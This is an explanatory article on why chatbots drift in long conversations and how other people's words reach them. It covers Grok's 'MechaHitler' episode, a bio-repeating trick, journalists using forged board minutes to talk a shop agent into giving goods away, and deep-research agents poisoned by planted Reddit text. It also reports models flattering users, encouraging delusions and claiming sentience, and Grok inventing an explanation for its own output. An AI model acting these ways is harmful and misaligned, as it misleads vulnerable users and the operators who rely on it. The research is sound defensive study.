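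Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier token when it computes the next one. In a smaller Llama model, the total weight on the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Attention to the system prompt and adherence to its instructions declined together, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. A method that boosted attention to the system prompt did help the model keep to its instructions, however. Both models are now very old, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about current products.

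Laban and colleagues studied competence rather than manners. They split each of 600 tasks into pieces, covering six areas including programming, arithmetic and summarising. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then supplies the numbers over the following turns. The researchers used another model to play the user and tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

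Models performed 39% worse on average when they received a task in pieces over several messages. When they received all the pieces in one message, they did about 95% as well as on the original task, so the wording did not cause the drop. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to produce the effect.

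The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and keep building on it after new information had made it wrong. They relied too heavily on their own earlier text. Repeating the user's information raised the average scores on four of the tasks but did not fully restore them.

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
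| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants, and they report a method that considerably reduces the drop in performance. Under either explanation, a polite user who explains a problem gradually can get much worse answers than one who explains it all at once.

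A model can improve early in a long conversation before it gets worse. *PASK* (2026) followed interactions of up to 60 turns and found that the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns nine to twelve. It later fell, ending 17.3% below where it began. GPT-5 Mini's score dropped from 86.7 to 70.3.

### Which conversations cause drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour closer to Bing's declaration of love to a journalist than losing track of a snowball problem. They looked inside three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

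The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and also answer as itself. In both cases they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction they called the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving like its usual self. When the researchers pushed the activations the other way, the models more readily claimed human lives or invented names, and a strong push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

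Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another model playing the user. The models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing help. All three drifted well outside it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, with all three simulated users. Requests for practical instructions, technical explanations and edits kept the models within that range. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and some requests for creative writing in a particular voice moved them out of it. Roose's questions about hidden desires are the kind of message that caused drift, while his question about a rake is the kind of practical request that kept the models in range.

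The user's latest message mattered most. Its meaning explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This suggests that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones less than the word "drift" implies. An emotional conversation may keep a model away from its usual manner largely because each new message is emotional. But the user's messages also respond to the model's, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

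A model could move away from the assistant without behaving badly. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the ordinary assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The position of the first reply correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52), and replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

To test whether the drift itself contributed to the harm, the researchers set a floor under it:

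h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the axis and τ is the floor. The formula raises the state to the floor if it lies below it and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying this at several layers cut harmful answers to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of general ability. In one earlier conversation, Qwen had told a user with worried relatives, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the floor in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion.

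These three models were already well behind the leading ones when the study appeared, and most of the conversations involved no humans. It is still unclear whether the same axis governs today's commercial chatbots. But a chatbot clearly doesn't need a hostile partner to start behaving oddly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model without any human partner drifts towards whatever character its training reinforced most.

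### Tests of newer models

Much of the 2026 research concerns users with delusions, because the damage from long conversations has been most visible among them. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They replayed 589 stretches of conversation to newer models and had them reply to each user message. Another model checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as encouraging a delusion or claiming a romantic bond.

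Newer models often did much better. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies to the same messages. Progress varied by company, and xAI's Grok 4.20, with its reasoning mode off, still reached about 70%. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again, its rate was 50.3%. They had chosen these parts of the conversations because the replies were harmful, so new replies were bound to be less harmful on average. Missing system prompts or saved memories may also explain some of the difference.

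Putting 350 more of the earlier messages before the same exchange raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Even after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, each additional 100 messages added about four percentage points to delusional behaviour and six to claims of a relationship, but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. Length itself therefore seems to matter over hundreds of messages, beyond the model's imitation of its own earlier replies. However, the evidence comes from only 18 people, and the newer models were continuing conversations that an older one had led astray, so they might never have reached that point on their own.

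Some models become more careful as a conversation goes on. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages portrayed a lonely, sleepless man whose odd experiences turn into psychotic beliefs, partly about the AI. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began to treat the situation as a mental health problem on day 5, and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7. Claude Opus 4.1 switched abruptly on day 21. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated it as a mental health problem.

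Models that recognised a problem did not always give suitable advice. Neither version of GPT-5.1 suggested that the man take a break from talking to it, whereas the three Claude 4.5 models did so on most days. Each model went through the script only once, and the messages became more alarming as the conversation went on, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of clearer warning signs. It does show that a long conversation can give a model evidence for caution as well as for going along with the user.

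In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) also tested models with conversation histories of different lengths. According to 404 Media, they compared replies to a first message with replies after 50 turns and after a full conversation of 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risk, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models and checks for flattery, claims to human experiences and other ways of fostering attachment. It used 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, broke 20.1% of the rules tested in these conversations, compared with 13.8% on a separate set of opening messages. GPT-6 Astra broke 24.0% and 19.2%, respectively. These increases don't measure drift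 alone, because a model that replies several times has several chances to break each rule. Still, for some models, a good first reply was an unreliable guide to later behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranked sixth on opening messages and 14th in the longer conversations.

### Provocateurs and ordinary users

People who set out to provoke a chatbot can still be very effective. Lu and colleagues tried prompts meant to make three models adopt a harmful character. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5% when asked the same questions without the manipulation. Such prompts can work in a single message, while other users escalate slowly over a long chat. Roose falls somewhere between a tester and an ordinary user, since he deliberately explored the chatbot's limits but did not ask for a declaration of love and tried to stop it.

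*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. These users were mostly not testing the chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Long conversations may produce such messages, or such messages may keep people talking, and the study leaves both possibilities open.

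These users matter for the provocation claim because they provoked the chatbot unintentionally, through sincerity, distress or persistence, which a company cannot treat as misuse. The researchers recruited people whose conversations had already gone badly, so the logs do not measure how often this happens. Most chats are short, and many involve the kind of practical task that kept the models steady in Lu's experiments.

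### What ends when the conversation ends

A new chat removes the quarrel or romance from the context. If Roose had cleared his conversation, as he later wrote that he could have, the context would no longer have contained the declaration of love that Bing returned to.

Saved memory can bring parts of an old conversation into a new one, and public posts can add other people's words, as happened with Grok in July 2025. Sometimes users carry text over themselves. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way. The personality seemed to persist because the user kept supplying the text that produced it.

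The model's tendency to respond this way also remains, because it is in the weights that all users share. Fortune (2023) reports that, months before Roose's conversation, an earlier version of the Bing chatbot told a user in India named Gupta that he was "alone and powerless" and that nobody would believe him. Two strangers can get similarly disturbing replies from similar systems without either having taught the chatbot anything.

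## How public posts and saved memory carry one person's words into other conversations

Starting a new chat clears old text only if the product keeps each person's text separate, and several products do not. Grok answers in public threads on X, with other people's posts in its context. Search tools copy strangers' posts and web pages into private conversations. Some agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks as well as talk, serve a whole office through one shared channel. In each case, one person's words can, within minutes, change what the model tells someone else, without changing the model's weights.

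### Grok in July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, announced that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the holiday weekend xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", a character from the video game *Wolfenstein*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another thread, in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods.

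xAI blamed a different change. In the explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions about how Grok should interpret posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI's engineers tested the instructions piece by piece and singled out three lines:

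- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last told it to reply "just like a human", to be engaging, and not to repeat information already in the post.

Suppose somebody posts an antisemitic remark and a second person tags Grok underneath to ask about it. Grok's context then contains both the remark and the question. Normally Grok would just assess the remark, but under these instructions it also used the remark as a guide to the tone of its reply. Once Grok had replied with similar hostility, its answer joined the thread, so a third person who tagged it there gave it a context with two hostile posts. xAI described much the same effect, saying the instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including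 any hate speech in the same X thread", and to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of refusing an unsavoury request. The rule against repetition may have made this worse, since a reply that has to be engaging and cannot restate a hateful remark is likely to add to it or attack it.

The explanation gave no figures for how much each line contributed, and nobody outside xAI could rerun the tests.

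### Whose doing it was

Musk emphasised the users' role. In a 9 July post quoted in CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to please and be manipulated". He was partly right, because users wrote the extremist posts whose tone Grok copied. Without those posts, the instruction to match the tone would have produced nothing worse than slang. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

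The timing suggests that xAI caused Grok's behaviour. Extremists were posting on X both before 7 July and after 8 July, when Grok came back and dismissed users' calls for the return of MechaHitler. In between, xAI had changed the text it placed in Grok's context. The Decoder reported that the company blamed faulty instructions, not the underlying model. If hateful users had taught Grok its views by altering its weights, deleting a few lines of instructions would not have fixed the problem.

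Two of xAI's changes overlapped, so it is harder to say which one caused the damage. According to NPR, xAI also removed the line about politically incorrect claims on that Tuesday. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, had already told Fortune (2025) that a change to the system prompt explained why Grok's political answers had moved to the right. The *New York Times* then tested successive versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion and discrimination. The newspaper was asking its own questions, so other people's posts are unlikely to have caused the shift.

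The public did contribute indirectly. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the toxic output did not surprise him, because the models behind chatbots are first trained on unfiltered online data. Grok could write like a neo-Nazi because neo-Nazis had been writing online for decades. But every large model learns from such data, and most did not call themselves MechaHitler that week, so the training data alone does not explain why Grok did.

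So xAI was mainly responsible for the episode, because it told the model to imitate user material that had always been there. The company's first public response made this harder to see. It thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find places where "training could be improved", which encourages people to think that what users had taught the model was the cause of the problem or the way to fix it.

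Grok also matched users' tone outside those 16 hours, though rarely in a way that software flagged as toxic. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public threads involving Grok, with about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. A program that detects toxic language flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, and three people then read each one. In most of them, Grok was either playing a character at a user's request or picking up a user's hostile language. One user, for example, asked Grok to translate an Indian message of condolence about floods in Nepal in the style of Snoop Dogg, with curse words. Another asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which explained the effect of heat on muscle proteins in equally foul language.

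These replies appeared in public threads, where the people whose posts had started the conversation could also read them. At least one insulting reply dates from 17 March, almost four months before the July update, so xAI's instructions seem to have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

The 0.09% rate is a minimum. The researchers point out that X may have deleted the worst replies before they collected them, and they sampled fewer conversations in July than in most other months. Their program found no threats or attacks on people's identity in a period that includes 8 July, so their sample almost certainly misses most of what Grok wrote that day.

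### Grok and the profile text in August 2026

Thirteen months later, users found a simpler way to make Grok post offensive statements. They put the statements in the biographies on their X profiles, then publicly asked Grok to repeat a biography word for word. Grok did so, posting calls for Musk's assassination and false accusations that he had committed a sex crime. This happened on Tuesday 11 August 2026, going by the first report in IBTimes UK. X soon removed much of the material and banned some of the accounts, but screenshots kept circulating.

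The explanation in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* came from the chatbot, which users had asked what went wrong. Neither xAI nor Musk had issued a formal statement when the article appeared. An explanation posted in July 2025 also came from the @grok account, but xAI's staff had written it after an investigation. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted that one on his blog and credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". A language model has no record of why it wrote an earlier reply. When asked, it produces a plausible account from the text in front of it and what it learned in training, so Grok's diagnosis is weak evidence of what went wrong.

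The diagnosis of prompt injection is also doubtful, because the term usually means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows the author's instructions instead of the user's. The biographies reportedly contained statements but no instructions. The person using Grok openly asked it to repeat those statements, and Grok did what that person wanted.

The episode closely resembles Tay's "repeat after me". In both cases a user wrote a sentence and got the bot to post it under its own name, where other people could take it for the bot's opinion. Neither bot had to learn anything for this to happen. But Tay's users had to crop the dictated sentence out of their screenshots, while Grok's had put it on a different page, so readers of the thread had little sign of where the words came from.

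The remedies also differ. Microsoft could have deleted Tay's command without losing much. Grok has no such command, because repeating text on request is part of following instructions, and xAI cannot remove that ability without making Grok worse at tasks people need, such as quoting and proofreading. It could instead check what Grok is about to post, or stop it from reading biographies. Users were also still getting bad output by asking for it directly. In March 2026, Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) relayed a Sky News report that X was urgently looking into hateful posts Grok had written in response to prompts, though Reuters could not verify the video behind the report.

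### One shop assistant for a whole newsroom

Other people's words can change what an AI agent does as well as what it says, as happened in the vending machine trial at the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs had already let a modified version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In mid-November 2025 they set up another in the newspaper's newsroom. Claudius was told to make a profit, and it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the workplace chat program Slack. The shop was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen. A journalist had to load the shelves and, because the machine had no sensors, log what was on them.

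Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Then The Wall Street Journal let in nearly 70 journalists. According to the newspaper's December account, the reporter Katherine Long used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, later told Claudius that it was violating a company rule, which was fake, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

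Anthropic replaced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Claudius went back to refusing discounts. Long returned with a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

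All the customers dealt with one agent, Claudius, which set one price for each item. A journalist who had never talked to Claudius could therefore take a free bottle of wine thanks to a colleague's forgery. With an ordinary chatbot, Long's 140 messages would have changed only her own conversation.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports the same thing on a smaller scale. One employee got Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, which every other customer then received. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion in a contest to choose a name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed this, mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who got the job, and announced that the colleague, Mihir, had become chief executive. The people running the project had to step in.

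Several things made these agents easy to mislead. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to the newspaper that Claudius could lose track of its goals more easily because its context had filled up with instructions and conversations. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models the public uses. Anthropic also suspected that the models' training to be helpful contributed, by leading them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius also had no good way to check a document that a customer gave it.

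Supervision by a second agent helped less than one might expect. In Anthropic's shops, the arrival of Seymour, the supervising agent, cut discounts by about 80% and halved giveaways. But Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic pointed out that both agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, worked better.

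The trial does not measure how often this would happen in normal business. Anthropic had gone to the newsroom because its own staff were growing tired of the game and it wanted people who would try hard to break the system. But the journalists needed only persistence and fake paperwork, which ordinary customers could also use. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that an agent of this kind was "really good" at a single task but got overwhelmed when people asked it for a hundred things in parallel, which a shared channel encourages.

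### What saved memory keeps, and for whom

Claudius could not hold the whole history of its shop in its context, so in the first phase of the project Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes on matters such as its balances and expected cash flow. Consumer chatbots use saved memory for a similar reason. Early systems put the full history back into the context, but performance got worse as conversations grew, so researchers began storing summaries and fetching only the relevant ones.

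A summary can keep a claim but omit its context. Suppose a user writes a story with ChatGPT and speaks as its narrator, a nurse. If the product saves a note that the user is a nurse, ChatGPT may later answer medical questions as if the user had medical training. The story made clear that the nurse was a character, but a new chat includes only the note, with nothing to indicate that it is wrong.

The 18 people interviewed in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* worried about the accuracy of what a chatbot remembers as well as about leaks, and they wanted to review, edit and sort the entries. But few of them knew how the feature works, and one, an AI researcher, had never used it. Some confused memory with training, and one of these feared that the company would train on the data "from the very beginning". A company may in fact save a note from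 a conversation and also train on the conversation, and deleting the note does not undo the training.

The interviews covered what people believe and did not test how a false note changes later replies. The most likely harm from notes about a user's tastes and opinions is that the chatbot becomes more agreeable to that user. OpenAI has said that memory can in some cases worsen sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One participant looked forward to a chatbot with memory because it would be "like someone who knows you", but stored details about a user also indicate what that user likes to hear.

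A saved note normally stays with the account it came from, but one person's words can still reach another person's conversations. If a chatbot reads a web page or a shared document and saves something from it, the note contains someone else's words, and the user may never learn how they got there. Several people or agents may also share one store. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that Grok Bot exposed the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, in his company's Slack after agents had shared one cloud computer. The information had been stored where an agent working for other people could reach it, and nobody had trained a model on it.

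### Planted text in search results

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The recommendation came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The person who posted it had not been trying to influence an AI system, but the joke reached strangers because a search brought it up.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied what happens when somebody does this on purpose. Deep-research agents take a question, run many web searches, and write a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where the public writes the content, mostly Reddit.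 The same few pages kept returning, so searching broadly may dilute a single bad page less than one might expect. OmniThink, for example, fetched one YouTube page for 11 different product-comparison questions.

The researchers then tested how far a short planted recommendation would travel. They changed nothing on the real web. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting something that did not exist, such as a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin. The planted text could have an effect only if the agent's own searches brought up the chosen page, so the overall success rate is a product:

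P(report names the product) = P(page comes up) × P(report names the product | page comes up).

| System | Page came up | Report named the invented product, when the page came up | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column, which excludes runs in which the agent never saw the planted words. Across all runs, a single sentence on one page still got an invented product into between a fifth and over a third of reports. When the systems received whole Reddit threads and the planted passage made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, the overall rates were still between 18% and 31%.

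These results are also relevant to planted notes, because the agents keep a store of findings and write the report from it. Co-STORM stored the planted text every time its search returned the page. OmniThink, which selects only the passages most relevant to each part of the report, was the hardest to mislead. A store therefore offers little protection if the software accepts whatever the search returns, and somewhat more if the software is selective.

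The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. Two of the three systems named an invented roadside assistance service in at least two thirds of the reports for which they had retrieved the page. The rate for an invented cryptocurrency was between 0% and 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the agents retrieved almost no recurring pages that the public could edit, which left the attack with few pages to target.

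All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, and a better model might be more likely to reject planted claims. Attacking commercial products would have meant publishing false claims on the real web, so the researchers could only count those products' citations. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites of this kind, while OpenAI's Deep Research took only 0.4% (three citations across 176 reports). A company's choice of sources seems to matter a great deal, although a system can retrieve pages that it does not cite.

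People already appear to be trying this. After an early version of the study came out, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said they had noticed similar manipulation and had changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions adapted from such forums, many about substances that US regulators have not approved. In their simulation, the planted text reached Co-STORM for 99 of the questions, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, recommended a compound that does not exist. Someone asking about a drug for their own use would have had no sign that the advice came from a single anonymous comment.

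Filtering did not solve the problem. Methods that look for unnatural wording failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than typical Reddit posts. Comparing finished reports also failed because a poisoned report closely resembled the clean one except for the added recommendation. Blocking eight large sites with user-written content stopped the attack through those sites and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers doubt that the score captures what the reports lost, including first-hand advice from people who had dealt with the same problem.

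The experiments also leave out moderators, who may delete a planted comment before any agent reads it. But search engines work from an index that lags behind the live web, so an agent could still receive the comment for a while after it is deleted.

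## What happens when public conversations become training data

A planted Reddit comment stops working once search engines no longer return it, but a conversation used for training can change a model's weights and so affect people who never saw it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train on at least some consumers' chatbot conversations, so their models could in principle absorb what users say. How likely this is depends on what the companies do with those conversations before they release a new model.

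### Which chats the companies use

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would start asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user declines. The change covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed.

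Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* is more critical, noting that Anthropic used to train on this data only if users had switched the setting on, and now may do so unless they switch it off. The change probably affects the makeup of the data as well as the amount, since people who go looking for a setting are unlikely to be typical users.

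Google's version of the switch is called Keep Activity. When it is on, Google can use a person's chats to train its generative models, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. When it is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. In that case, Google also collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats and may use both the feedback and the chats to improve its models. Google also uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, regardless of the settings.

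Meta has given people less control. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out of training, although Meta said it would not use deleted content in future training. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would soon start training on EU users' questions to Meta AI and on adults' public posts and comments. People there could object to the use of their public data.

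| Company | How a consumer keeps future chats out | Chats the company leaves out anyway | What it may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opting out in the settings or through the privacy portal | Temporary chats, and business and API data by default | The whole conversation attached to a rating |
| Anthropic | Turning off the model improvement setting | Incognito chats and commercial accounts | Rated conversations, and chats flagged for safety review |
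| Google | Turning off Keep Activity | Temporary chats | Feedback with the last 24 hours of chats, and anonymised data made from chats |
| Meta (as of November 2024) | No opt-out outside Brazil and Europe | Chats the user has deleted, in future training | Public posts on Facebook and Instagram |

These rules change often, sometimes without an announcement. The exception for ratings is missing from the version of OpenAI's policy page dated 13 March 2026 but appears in a later version.

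Consent settings protect the privacy of people who would rather not contribute, but they don't stop trolls, who can leave data sharing on. Each well-behaved person who opts out slightly raises the trolls' share of the remaining data.

### What happens to a chat before training

Once a chat is eligible for training, the companies try to remove signs of who wrote it. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it automatically separates chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obscures sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to the outside firms that help review them. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data.

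Removing the link between conversations and user accounts protects privacy but could make trolls harder to spot. Five hundred abusive chats from one account are obviously one person's work, but without the account link they look like chats from 500 people. A company can avoid this problem by checking for suspicious accounts before it removes the link, but it is unclear from the public descriptions whether any company does.

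The companies are vaguer about how they remove harmful content. The filters for hate speech and spam that OpenAI describes in most detail apply to text from the public web. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it also used safety classifiers, programs that sort text or images by type, to prevent or reduce the use of harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists methods the company may use to catch material that is illegal in the EU, including keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

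Most of what people typed at Tay was legal, as insults usually are. A filter that removed all illegal content could therefore still let through a long conversation in which a user coaxes a chatbot into making vile remarks about feminists. OpenAI's summary describes its text data as filtered for quality and safety, which may cover such a conversation, but it gives no figures for how much the filters remove or miss.

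Meta describes its cleaning in similarly general terms. It says it may remove duplicates and low-quality content, and that it sometimes labels data by sentiment, topic, safety or relevance, or adds human ratings. Labels let a company keep a bad exchange, rather than delete it, and train the model to answer differently.

Google does something like this with human reviewers. They read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If a user talks Gemini into using a slur and the chat reaches a reviewer, the user's message may well end up in the training data with a decent reply after it. (Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.)

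Training comes after this cleaning and review. OpenAI says it may use different types of information in data preparation, pretraining and further training, but it does not specify which of these stages use users' chats. The stages after pretraining usually involve far less data, so each conversation used there has more weight. After training, the developer can test the new checkpoint and hold it back if it behaves badly.

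This can happen fairly quickly. OpenAI collected some of the data for GPT-6 Astra as late as 6 August 2026 and placed the model on the EU market on 3 September, four weeks later. The August date applies to the training data as a whole, so the newest chats in it may be from earlier.

### What the companies disclose about particular models

European rules have made it easier to find out whether a model learned from users. The EU gives developers a template for summarising their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must disclose whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their products, including AI models.

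OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether interactions with GPT-6 Astra had helped train it, probably because the public could not talk to the model before its release. It ticked "Yes" to the next question, about its other products, and explained that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings. Someone who read only the first answer could conclude that the model had learned nothing from users.

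Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) answers "Yes" to both questions for its model Muse Spark. Meta put Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, but the summary, updated in July, gives June as the latest date for the model's training data. Meta therefore seems to have kept training the model after its release, perhaps on conversations with the released version. That would fit Meta's general statement that it adds new data from people's interactions on a rolling basis. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists users' interactions with the model among the training data.

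None of this shows how much of the data came from chats. The template covers which services the user data came from and whether it consists of text, images, audio or video, but not the amount, so the same box would be ticked for a model trained on ten thousand conversations or ten billion.

Users' words could also influence a model indirectly. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. If one of those models had picked up a habit from users, such as praising every idea, the text it wrote could pass the habit on even if the new training data contained no original chats. This feedback loop would be hard to notice, because a filter for abuse would not flag polite, slightly flattering text. OpenAI's summary does not indicate whether this has happened.

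### What people praise

Companies do not publish their chat logs, so researchers mostly work with two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and choose the better answer. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Chatbot Arena attracts people who want to test models, so its chats are shorter and include more odd requests. WildChat is closer to everyday use, but its users also knew they were sharing their chats.

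In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched both collections for implicit feedback, meaning messages that reveal what the user thought of the last reply. "Great job!" is positive feedback, and asking the chatbot to label an axis it forgot is negative. They marked up 109 conversations by hand and found a lot of feedback. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained it. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

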